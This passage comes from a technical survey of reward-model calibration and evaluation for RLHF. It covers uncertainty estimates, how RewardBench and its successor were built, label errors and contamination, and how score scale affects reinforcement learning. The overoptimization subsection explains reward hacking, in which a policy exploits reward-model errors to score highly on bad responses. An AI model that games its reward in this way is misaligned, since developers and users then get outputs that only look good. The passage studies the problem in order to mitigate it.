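$$\text{RS} = \frac{CT}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{CF}{F + 0.2T},$$

where $T$ and $F$ are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and $CT$ and $CF$ are the numbers of confident ones among them.

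Suppose a model ranks 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly, and is confident about 400 of those 800 and 40 of the 200 it gets wrong. Its score is 0.37. If it were confident about every pair, its score would rise to 0.40, even though its uncertainty estimates would then be useless. A high score can therefore come from accuracy as much as from good uncertainty estimates.

The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small networks on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. The Bayesian head and the ensemble of small networks both rely on a frozen language model, and they did much better with a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which had already been trained on preference pairs, than with a general-purpose Qwen3 model. With Qwen3, they did worse than dropout and the ensemble of adapters, which adjust the language model itself.

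*RewardUQ* attributes the diminishing returns from larger models to overconfidence. As model size increased, confident errors declined more slowly than confident correct predictions increased. The clearest failure was the ensemble of small networks on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where the calibration error of the bounds rose sharply.

### Ensembles that reproduce disagreement

An ensemble can also represent differences among people. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern and colleagues let each member of an ensemble cast a weighted vote for the response it scores higher. The ensemble's prediction for A is

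$$\hat p = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j \,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,A) > r_j(x,B)\big],$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the weight of member $j$ and the weights add up to 1. Pairwise calibration requires $\hat p$ to match the annotators' split on every single pair, not just on average as a low ECE does.

Finding a perfect ensemble is computationally intractable in general, but a small ensemble can approximate one. If every annotator had a consistent reward function, the votes of $k$ randomly drawn annotators would have a mean squared error of at most $1/(4k)$. Twenty-five members would be enough for an error of 0.01, or a typical miss of 10 percentage points.

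Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one member at a time. If 70% of annotators prefer A and the first member votes for A, the ensemble's prediction is 1, which leaves an error of −0.3. They train the next member to fit the remaining errors, which pushes it to vote for B on this pair, and then readjust all the weights. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the prediction is 0.7, which matches the share of annotators who prefer A.

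They trained ensembles of up to eight members on four data sets with several labels per pair. Three have human labels, and the fourth has labels derived from reward model scores. On held-out prompts, ensembles of two to four members already had a lower squared error than any single model casting all-or-nothing votes could achieve. The improvement levelled off at about six members.

That comparison leaves out an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same shares. On a pair with a 70/30 split, such a model can predict 0.7 with a reward gap of 0.85 and have no error, while an all-or-nothing vote has a squared error of at least 0.09. The result therefore doesn't show that an ensemble is better calibrated than a single Bradley-Terry model. The ensemble does add a set of distinct, consistent viewpoints, each of which can be used to train a separate language model.

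The errors on these data sets also include noise from the small number of annotators. With four labels per pair and a true split of 70/30, even a perfect ensemble would have an average squared error of 0.05. This noise adds the same amount to every ensemble's expected error, so it doesn't change how they rank by expected error.

### Choosing a correction

The choice depends on the results of a test on held-out human labels. The developer should draw reliability diagrams for all pairs together, for each topic, and for pairs where the longer response scores higher.

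| Finding or need | Tool | Data required |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps too wide or too narrow everywhere | One temperature | About 1,000 labelled pairs |
| Different errors on different topics | One temperature per topic | Hundreds of labelled pairs per topic, or more |
| People often prefer the short response when the long one scores higher | Length correction | Scored responses, plus labels to check the result |
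| One language model's responses score too high | CHARM | Arena ratings, new responses and retraining |
| Scores with different spreads across prompts in reinforcement learning | Ranks among sampled responses | About 100 responses per prompt |
| Deciding which pairs to label next | An ensemble or a Bayesian head | The original training pairs |
| Representing distinct groups of preferences | A pairwise-calibrated ensemble | Several labels per pair |

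The developer should fit the temperature after making any corrections that can change rankings, because a length correction or retraining changes the score gaps that the temperature rescales. The developer also needs one set of labelled pairs to fit the corrections and another to test them. If a simple and a complex correction do about equally well on the test pairs, the simple one is safer because it is less likely to overfit a small sample.

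## Reading a RewardBench score

Temperature scaling can correct a reward model's probabilities without changing its RewardBench score. Developers still use this score more than any other to compare reward models, and much of the evidence on graded labels relies on it. How informative a score is depends largely on where the benchmark's pairs and labels came from.

### The construction of RewardBench

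Lambert and colleagues assembled RewardBench mostly from existing evaluation sets.

| Category | Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a strong chatbot, or with a high rating | From a weak chatbot, or with a low rating |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the instruction | Looks good but misses the instruction, or has a slightly lower rating |
| Safety | 740 | Refuses 490 harmful requests and answers 250 harmless ones that sound harmful | Does the opposite |
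| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code, or a reference solution to a maths problem | Code with a bug, or a model's wrong solution |

One Chat subset pairs responses from GPT-4 Turbo with responses from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model. Other pairs come from MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rated the two responses differently. Chat Hard draws mainly on LLMBar, a set of comparisons designed to fool AI judges. In its largest subset, the rejected response answers a similar but different instruction.

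Simple rules produced many of RewardBench's labels, though Lambert and colleagues describe the pairs as human-verified. Land and Bikel (2026) explain in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that in the AlpacaEval part of Chat, the response from the model with the higher overall win rate was labeled as better. People then checked the ranking, but without separate criteria for the content.

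Every pair counts equally within Chat, Chat Hard and Safety. In Reasoning, maths and code each count for half of the category score, although there are 447 maths pairs and 984 code pairs. The overall score is the plain average of the four categories. A mistake on a Chat pair therefore lowers the overall score by 0.070 points, more than five times the 0.013 points lost for a mistake on a code pair.

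The original leaderboard also included a fifth category, Prior Sets, which consisted of older preference test sets and had half the weight of each of the others. A model can therefore have two RewardBench scores. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model, scored 89.0% with Prior Sets and 90.4% in later tables without them.

### The construction of RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unreleased questions that people had typed into chatbots. Outside the Ties category, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% on the original RewardBench.

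| Category | Prompts | What the chosen response does | How the makers checked the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to agree |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | Meets a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program, then a person |
| Math | 183 | Gives the right answer | A majority vote among model answers, then a person |
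| Safety | 450 | Declines what it should decline | GPT-4o with a rubric, then a person |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question the user asked | People checked the method, not each prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several right answers | A person |

Requiring both judges to agree removed about 30% of the Factuality prompts. Two papers that share an author, Sander Land, give different figures for how many of the Safety examples people checked. Malik and colleagues say all of them, while Land and Bikel say roughly half.

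Ties tests whether a model gives equally good answers similar scores. For the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow", every correct colour should score higher than every wrong one. The gap between the lowest correct answer and the highest wrong one should also be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct answers. Suppose a model gives red a score of 5, the other correct colours 4, and brown 3.5. It meets the first condition but not the second, because brown is only 0.5 below the lowest correct score, while the correct scores differ by 1.

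Malik and colleagues describe Ties as a test of calibration between valid answers. It catches arbitrary preferences, since a gap of 1 in favor of "red" over an equally valid answer would mean that 73% of people prefer "red". But multiplying every score by ten changes neither Ties result, so Ties can't detect overconfidence that comes from the scale of the scores.

The final score is an unweighted average of the six category scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

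Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, for example, scores 94.3% on the original and 75.3% on RewardBench 2. Part of the drop comes from the format, since the correct response must now beat three others instead of one. A model that wins 94.3% of single comparisons would win all three 83.9% of the time if they were independent. Errors on the same prompt tend to occur together, which would reduce the effect of the format, so it probably explains at most about 10 of the 19 points.

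### Scores in late 2026

The table combines results from Liu and colleagues, Malik and colleagues, and *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026). All scores are percentages.

| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.8 | 86.5 | 96.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 92.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 75.4 |
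| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 67.6 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | Not reported | 82.1 | Not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge | Not reported | 79.5 | Not reported |
| RightDiff-Qwen3-8B | 86.1 | Not reported | 76.1 |

The RightDiff result dates from November 2026. The other results are from 2025, so newer models may now score higher, especially general-purpose models used as judges.

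Top RewardBench scores are already close to the maximum. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025), nearly all the reward models built from 40 language models scored between 90 and 95% on Chat. Liu and colleagues found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80% to over 90% did not reliably improve results on newer benchmarks. They also note that 16 of the top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data, so their high scores are not independent of one another.

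A claim to the best result depends on which models are compared. RightDiff is a judge model that lists the differences between two responses before choosing one. Chen and colleagues call it state of the art because its average over RewardBench and RM-Bench, 81.1%, is the highest in their table. The table omits Skywork-Reward-V2, and even its 1.7-billion-parameter version averages 84.5% by Liu and colleagues' figures. On RewardBench alone, ArmoRM scores 4.3 points higher than RightDiff in Chen and colleagues' table.

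### The size of an error

RewardBench penalizes a model equally whether the rejected response leads by 0.1 or by 5, although a lead of 5 means the model gave the wrong answer a 99.3% probability. Log loss and a calibration measure on the same pairs would distinguish these errors. Lambert and colleagues published the individual scores behind their results, so anyone can compute both measures for the models they tested.

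### Sampling error and differences between runs

A category score based on $n$ pairs with accuracy $p$ has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error is 2.1 percentage points for the 456 Chat Hard pairs at 70% accuracy, and 4.0 points for the 160 Precise Instruction Following prompts at 50%. Averaging over categories lowers it to about 0.7 points for a typical overall score on RewardBench and 1.2 on RewardBench 2. These figures assume independent pairs, but the code pairs cover the same 164 problems in six programming languages, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

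When two models face the same pairs, a direct comparison is more precise. Pairs that both models rank correctly, or both rank wrongly, say nothing about which is better. If one model alone is right on $b$ pairs and the other alone is right on $c$, the difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

None of this accounts for random variation between training runs. Malik and colleagues list two reward models with the same base model, data, learning rate and number of passes, which scored 60.0% and 59.1% on RewardBench 2. Another such pair scored 72.9% and 71.9%. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of five will on average score 1.2 points above the mean, so a developer who reports only the best run gains about a point without improving the method.

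Ordinary training choices can change a score by several points. In one configuration, a second pass over the data raised the RewardBench 2 score from 60.0% to 63.5%. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models on the same preference data from different versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The reward model built on the pretrained version scored 72.9% on RewardBench, and one built on an instruction-tuned version scored 84.2%. Replacing Llama with the best model of similar size improved results by 3 to 14%. A gain of one or two points from a single run is therefore weak evidence that a new kind of label or loss helps, particularly if the baseline received less tuning.

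### Responses that differ in style or source

A reward model can sometimes pick the chosen response without judging its quality. Many Chat pairs come from chatbots of very different strength, whose styles also differ. In the maths pairs, the chosen solution is a human reference and the rejected one comes from a language model. In Safety, a model that always prefers refusals would be right on 490 of 740 pairs, or 66%. RewardBench 2 Safety has one refusal and three compliant responses per prompt, so a model that prefers refusals would probably score even higher there.

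RM-Bench separates substance from style. Each response has a concise version, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with markdown formatting. In easy comparisons, the correct response has the more elaborate style. In normal comparisons the styles match, and in hard ones the wrong response has the more elaborate style. Liu and colleagues report the following accuracies.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
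|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 80.4% | 71.5% | 55.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The first model scores 94.3% on RewardBench, yet is less accurate than random guessing when the wrong response has the more elaborate style. This weakness would not show up on RewardBench alone. An easier check is to score a trivial rule, such as "pick the longer response", on every category. A model's high score means less in categories where the rule also does well.

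Reward models also tend to give higher scores to responses from the language model they were built on. Malik and colleagues tested this on 977 prompts with responses from eight models and found a slight but statistically significant effect. They used responses from many different models in RewardBench 2 partly for this reason.

### Wrong labels

Land and Bikel looked for wrong labels by studying which models agree with them. They collected answers from 114 language models, six of them reward models, on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. They then fitted a formula from item response theory, a branch of statistics that was developed for human exams:

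$$P(\text{model agrees with the label}) = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's overall ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty, and $a$ sets how sharply the probability changes with ability. The probability of agreeing with the label is $c$ for the weakest models and $d$ for the strongest.

On a hard item with a correct label, weak models guess and strong models mostly agree with the label, whereas agreement with a wrong label falls as ability rises. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each item twice, once with $d = 1$ and once with $d = 0$, and flagged the 874 items whose answers $d = 0$ fitted better. The percentages below exclude items on which the generative models were unanimous or had a tie for the most common answer.

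| Benchmark and category | Flagged items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Chat | 26 | 13% |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 41 | 10% |
| RewardBench, Safety | 15 | 4% |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 4 | Under 1% |
| RewardBench 2, Factuality | 37 | 10% |
| RewardBench 2, Precise Instruction Following | 23 | 21% |
| RewardBench 2, Math | 13 | 9% |
| RewardBench 2, Safety | 24 | 7% |
| RewardBench 2, Focus | 42 | 10% |
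| RM-Bench, Chat, hard comparisons | 112 | 32% |

Given arguments for both sides, GPT-5.4 classified 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the others. Land and Bikel read every item above a stricter threshold themselves, including 54 from RewardBench and 63 from RewardBench 2.

Some of the labelling errors are obvious. In one Chat Hard pair, the chosen response claims that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings, while the rejected response is shorter and accurate. In a Safety pair, the chosen response refuses to help draft a legal notice about a shared fence. A RewardBench 2 maths item involves solving an equation that contains both $c$ and $C$, and the chosen response confuses the two. That label conflicted with the judgement of every generative model in the study, although a person had supposedly checked it.

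In RM-Bench, the concise version of a correct answer is sometimes too short to answer the prompt. One chosen response to a programming task only restates the task in a sentence, while the rejected one contains a working program. A model that prefers the program isn't showing a bias towards long responses. Low scores on the hard chat comparisons therefore partly reflect flaws in the benchmark, though only 3% of hard maths comparisons and 5% of hard safety comparisons were flagged.

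The audit has errors too. One supposed mislabel in RewardBench concerns a function that should average the integers from $n$ to $m$ and round to the nearest integer. The chosen code rounds 26.5 down and the rejected code rounds it up. Land and Bikel call the chosen code wrong, but the average of consecutive integers is always whole or halfway between two integers, and 26 is as close to 26.5 as 27 is. The method also flagged six questions from GPQA, a science test whose answers experts had confirmed. On these, strong models seem to have given the same tempting wrong answer. Since language models supplied the answers and most of the verdicts, a bias they share would look like an error in the benchmark.

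These findings are compatible with human verification. A person who sees a response already marked as better may accept it without checking each claim, and agreeing with a label on a matter of taste is not a mistake. Small checks also miss rare errors. If annotators review 50 hard pairs and agree with 49 of the labels (98%), the 95% confidence interval for the error rate still runs from about 0.1% to 11%. If 4% of all the labels were wrong, a check of this size would have a 40% chance of finding at most one error.

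The flagged pairs can still affect comparisons between models. The 86 in RewardBench account for about 4.6 points of the overall score, more than the difference between many neighbouring models on the leaderboard. Land and Bikel have released a list of suspect items, so a developer can compute scores with and without them.

### Overlap with training data

A model that has seen the test pairs in training may reproduce their labels, including the wrong ones. Land and Bikel used this to look for contamination. On the flagged preference items, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the benchmark's label 78% of the time, while the other reward models averaged 38%.

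One possible reason is that some of the public data sets Skywork used for training overlap with the benchmarks. Another is that its developers chose data or models that did well on public tests. Land and Bikel could not check for overlap, because Skywork has not released the training data for this generation of models.

Skywork-Reward-V2 might also agree with these labels without having seen them, because it is unusually good at ignoring style. Roughly three quarters of the preference items above the stricter threshold come from RM-Bench, where a model that ignores style will often score a short chosen response higher. Reporting the 78% separately for each benchmark would help distinguish these explanations.

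Developers can search their training data for the benchmark's prompts and responses, including near-copies. They should also search any public data set they reuse, because it may contain the same overlaps. Outsiders can partly check for this by testing models on new prompts. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two benchmarks were less closely related for other developers' models than for their own, which they see as a possible sign that those developers had tuned their models to the original RewardBench.

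### What this means for finer labels

Random errors in the test labels can't create the gains reported for graded labels. If 5% of the test labels are wrong at random, a true improvement of 2 points is measured as 1.8 points. Systematic errors and preferences that the training labels share with the benchmark can both create gains.

The gains in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* are averages over several runs, so they are unlikely to be due to luck in training. But Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, which supplied the simulated grades, picks the wrong response in 58% of RM-Bench's hard comparisons, and the smaller models may have learned its bias toward elaborate style. Testing the smaller models on RM-Bench would show whether they did.

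Kim and colleagues' gains have a different weakness. GPT-4 rated both their training data and the MT-Bench responses in RewardBench, which account for about 7 points of the overall score. A model that learns GPT-4's preferences in more detail has an advantage in ranking those responses, even if people don't share the preferences.

The same problem may affect RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues trained two reward models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each on a different data set. The model trained on Tulu 3 data, which GPT-4o had labelled, scored 75.4% on Factuality, and the one trained on Skywork data scored 62.5%. GPT-4o also helped to label the Factuality prompts. The Tulu 3 data may teach more about factual accuracy, but we would need labels from human fact-checkers to rule out GPT-4o's preferences as the reason for the higher score.

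Finer labels may still improve ranking, but small RewardBench gains from AI labels are not enough to show whether they do. Kaufmann and colleagues' experiment with human grades is better evidence, and it showed no significant gain.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a developer trains model P on binary labels and model Q on graded labels from an AI judge.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
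|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% | 89.0% | 86.0% |
| Q | 95.0% | 75.9% | 90.0% | 89.0% | 87.5% |

The whole 1.5-point gain comes from Chat Hard, where Q ranks 346 of the 456 pairs correctly and P ranks 319. Q alone is right on 49 pairs and P alone on 22. Q's lead on Chat Hard is 5.9 points with a standard error of 1.8, so the choice of test pairs is unlikely to explain it.

The developer then removes the 41 flagged pairs. Q had agreed with the label on 33 of them and P on 16. On the remaining 415 pairs, Q scores 75.4% and P 73.0%. Q's lead shrinks to 2.4 points, with a standard error of 1.7, and adds only 0.6 points to the overall score.

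Next, the developer trains each model three more times. Over four runs, P averages 86.2% overall and Q averages 86.7%, a difference of 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.4. On RM-Bench, Q beats P by 7 points on the easy comparisons but trails by 11 on the hard ones. Q has probably learned the judge's preference for elaborate responses. P is the safer choice for ranking, but both models need a calibration test before anyone uses their probabilities.

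A report of a RewardBench result should therefore state:

- the version of the benchmark, and whether the average includes Prior Sets
- the score and number of pairs for each category, with standard errors
- the base model, the number of training runs and settings tried, and whether the score is an average or the best result
- who or what labelled the training data, and whether the same models helped to make or filter the benchmark
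- how the developer searched for overlap with the test data, and what the search found
- the score without the flagged pairs
- RM-Bench results for easy, normal and hard comparisons separately
- log loss and ECE on held-out human labels, with the rule that turns scores into probabilities
- the strongest earlier models, even if they score higher

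## Predicting how a reward model will perform in use

A reward model with good benchmark and calibration results may still perform poorly in use. Some uses depend only on the order of its scores, while others depend on the size of the gaps between them. Reinforcement learning also depends on how well the reward model suits the language model being trained.

### Where the size of the gaps matters

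Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores for responses to the same prompt. A developer could double the scores on one prompt, cube them on the next and add 100 on a third without changing which responses are chosen. Calibration would matter only for a further decision, such as whether the top response is far enough ahead to stop drawing more.

In reinforcement learning, the usual objective is the average score minus $\lambda$ times a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which is the language model as it was before this training. For each prompt, the best possible policy under this objective is

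$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy. Suppose it gives three responses equal probability, their scores are 2, 1 and 0, and $\lambda$ is 1. The best policy then produces them 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% of the time. If the scores double to 4, 2 and 0, the shares become 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Halving $\lambda$ has exactly the same effect, because only the ratio $r/\lambda$ enters the formula.

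If the scores 2, 1 and 0 are calibrated, the policy produces the two highest-scoring responses in the same proportion as people prefer them. The ratio of their shares, 66.5 to 24.5, equals the 73 to 27 split that the Bradley-Terry model predicts for a gap of 1. Doubling the scores raises the penalty term (the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting policy) from 0.27 to 0.66. The doubled scores predict that people will prefer the new policy's responses to the old one's 74% of the time, but the true figure is 67%.

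An error of scale is therefore harmless if the developer tunes $\lambda$ separately for each reward model and judges the results by some other standard. It does harm if the developer copies $\lambda$ from another project or changes the reward model without retuning $\lambda$.

#### Normalising scores within each prompt

Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several responses per prompt and normalises their scores. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, give the formula:

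$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is the score of response $i$, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. The advantage $A_i$ sets how strongly training encourages or discourages response $i$. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.82, so the advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 give the same advantages. Normalisation removes any constant added to a prompt's scores and any scaling error, even if the error differs between coding and poetry prompts.

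Normalising the scores for each prompt preserves the order of the responses and their relative spacing. Scores of 2, 1.8 and 0 become 0.82, 0.59 and −1.41, so if the reward model overrates the middle response, the error remains, as does any bias towards long responses. Normalisation also discards some useful information about how large the differences between scores are. Scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 produce the same advantages as 2, 1 and 0, so a prompt on which the responses are practically tied affects the policy as much as one on which they clearly differ.

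Choi and colleagues go further and keep only the ranks of the responses. The best response gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. They argue that reward models learn which response is better more reliably than how much better it is. On summaries and chat, their method reached higher rewards than GRPO at the same training step, and a judge model mostly preferred its responses.

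Some of that gain may come from larger updates. With eight responses per prompt, the squared rank advantages average 1.71, compared with 1 for GRPO. Choi and colleagues also note that their policy moves away from its starting point faster. A GRPO run with all advantages multiplied by 1.3 would help show how much of the gain comes from ignoring the gaps between rewards.

Subtracting the average causes a different problem when answers can be plainly wrong. If three wrong answers score −3, −2 and −1, their average is −2, and the least bad one gets a positive advantage. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by keeping the baseline at or above the lowest score that counts as correct. With that threshold at 0, all three answers get negative advantages. The fix needs a score with a fixed zero, which a Bradley-Terry reward model doesn't have.

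#### Filtering and human review

Filtering and human review involve comparing cases from different prompts, so a given probability must mean the same thing for every prompt. Suppose a wrong decision costs $20 and a human review costs $2. If reviewers are always right, a review is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 10%, so the system should accept a verdict without review only if it is at least 90% likely to be right.

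Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) show in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* how such a rule can go wrong. They tested a judge that estimates the probability that a single answer is correct. Among the answers it scored above 0.9, the share that were correct depended heavily on the subject.

| Type of task | Answers scored above 0.9 | Share correct | Expected cost of accepting one |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 224 | 94% | $1.20 |
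| Following instructions | 197 | 91% | $1.80 |
| Mathematics | 128 | 87% | $2.60 |
| Graduate-level science | 49 | 76% | $4.80 |
| Code | 487 | 74% | $5.20 |

The last column applies the $20 cost from the example. Accepting a code answer costs more than twice as much as reviewing it, even though the judge's score clears the cut-off. Refitting the probabilities on 100 labelled code answers lowered ECE on code from 0.142 to 0.090, so some miscalibration remained. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a model reading code without running it can't predict which hidden test will fail.

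### Do benchmark scores predict results?

The most direct way to judge a reward model is to train a language model with it and ask people about the responses. Frick, Li and colleagues did this for nine reward models in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) to find out which measurements can predict the outcome without that training. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. One contains 16,038 votes by Chatbot Arena users on pairs of responses from 20 language models. The other has 2,555 prompts from existing tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following, each with 32 responses that a program can check.

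The training experiment began with 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the response it scored highest became the chosen response, and one at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected response. One copy of Llama was trained with DPO on each of the nine resulting data sets. The nine models then ran on Chatbot Arena for six days and, together with three comparison models that had not had this training, received 12,190 votes.

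The best policy scored 1216 and the worst 1172, a difference that corresponds to winning about 56% of direct comparisons. The original Llama scored 1178. Four of the nine policies clearly beat it, and four scored slightly below it, within the margin of error. Larger reward models did not consistently produce better policies. The largest, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy, and the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model did better than the 20-billion-parameter version.

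Frick and colleagues report that accuracy on the human votes best predicted these results, with an overall correlation of 0.77. A reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the results slightly better than its average score, perhaps because training exploits a reward model's weaknesses. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena results.

The experiment had only nine policies, so its correlations are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and searching across many metrics and categories exaggerates how well the best one predicts performance. Frick and colleagues also picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, so the negative correlation applies to differences among strong models and doesn't mean that a model scoring 60% would have been a better choice than one scoring 90%. Because the reward models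 only ranked responses, the experiment couldn't have detected any benefit from calibrated gaps between scores.

#### The RewardBench 2 experiments

Malik and colleagues studied the same question for RewardBench 2 with far more reward models. In the best-of-n experiment, each of 113 reward models chose among 16 responses per prompt on seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the average result was 0.87. Factuality was the most predictive category, and scores in the Math category predicted results in mathematics and coding well.

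The responses came from a fairly weak language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT. Malik and colleagues had tried stronger models, but those got so many answers right that the choice among 16 responses mattered less, and results on different tests no longer correlated with one another. The 0.87 may therefore be too high for a developer whose language model is already good at the task.

The reinforcement learning experiments used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, with 17 reward models and the same Tulu model as the starting policy. The Tulu model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training.

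| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine matched to the policy | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three matched but deliberately bad | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Two trained only on Skywork data | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

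A reward model is "matched" if it was built from the same line of models as the policy and trained on prompts like those in the PPO run. The nine good matched models all led to nearly the same result, although their benchmark scores differed by almost 19 points. The three Llama-based models scored highest on the benchmark and in best-of-16 sampling, but they barely improved the policy in PPO.

The figures imply a correlation of about 0.72 between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results across all 17 models, but about −0.72 without the three deliberately bad ones. Developers can therefore use the benchmark to rule out very poor reward models. Among decent ones, the score is a poor guide to PPO results, and a mismatch can outweigh any advantage in score.

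Differences in score scale might explain part of the mismatch effect. Malik and colleagues reran the mismatched models with a penalty weight of 0.0325 instead of 0.05, which is equivalent to making the scores about 1.5 times as large, and found the same gap. This rules out modest differences in scale as the explanation, but the scales of reward models can differ by much more.

These findings conflict less with those of Frick and colleagues than they first appear to. Scores on the two versions of RewardBench correlate at 0.97 across the 17 models, so the newer benchmark does not explain the difference in results. Both studies found that, among strong reward models, a high RewardBench score is a poor guide to performance in training. Mismatch doesn't fully explain the PPE results, though, because one of the reward models that failed to improve Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B,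 comes from the same family.

Two later papers support this. *R-Align* (2026), a study of judges that explain their verdicts, reports a correlation of only 0.366 between accuracy on HelpSteer3 and the quality of the trained policies, although the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, a narrow range that makes a correlation hard to detect. It also reports that a measure that checked the judges' reasons as well predicted policy quality better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that must suit individual users, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with both best-of-n and PPO results than those of other benchmarks. A benchmark that resembles the intended use seems to be more useful than a harder general one.

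### Overoptimization

A reward model's mistakes matter more as a developer searches harder for high scores. Suppose 1% of a language model's responses are bad but have a feature that makes the reward model score them above all the others. Best-of-n picks such a response 4% of the time with 4 samples, 47% with 64 and 92% with 256. Temperature scaling can't help, because it doesn't change which response scores highest.

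Researchers call this overoptimization, or reward hacking when a trained policy does it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, is the standard early account. They used a large reward model in place of human judges. Its score rose and then fell, while the score from a smaller reward model kept rising. The best-of-n results for MMPO, where the plain loss stopped improving after 64 samples, fit this pattern. Frick and colleagues found that many reward models made worse choices on a coding test as the number of samples grew towards 32.

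In reinforcement learning, the scale of the scores affects how much the policy exploits a mistake. If the same bad responses start at 1% of the total and score 5 points above all the others, the best policy under the objective produces them 60% of the time with $\lambda = 1$ and 11% of the time with $\lambda = 2$. If the scores double while $\lambda$ stays at 1, it produces almost nothing else. An overconfident reward model therefore makes overoptimization worse even if it misranks no more pairs than a calibrated one.

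A developer can also correct the reward model during training. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a policy that trains on predicted outcomes of research runs. When the predictor stayed fixed, the gap between predicted and real reward grew to about 2.0 by step 96. When the experimenters periodically refitted it on real outcomes, the gap was 0.85 at step 96 and fell to 0.17 by step 128. Refitting can change the order of the predictions as well as their scale, so the result is stronger evidence for using fresh labels than for calibration itself.

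### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this happens when reward variance is low, meaning that the responses the current policy is likely to write get nearly equal scores. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of that variance. If the variance is a thousandth as large, the minimum time is ten times as long.

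To test the theory, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and relabelled UltraFeedback with it. They then trained five reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback pairs and pairs written by the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They made a sixth by compressing the true rewards without changing their order. All the scores were on a common scale.

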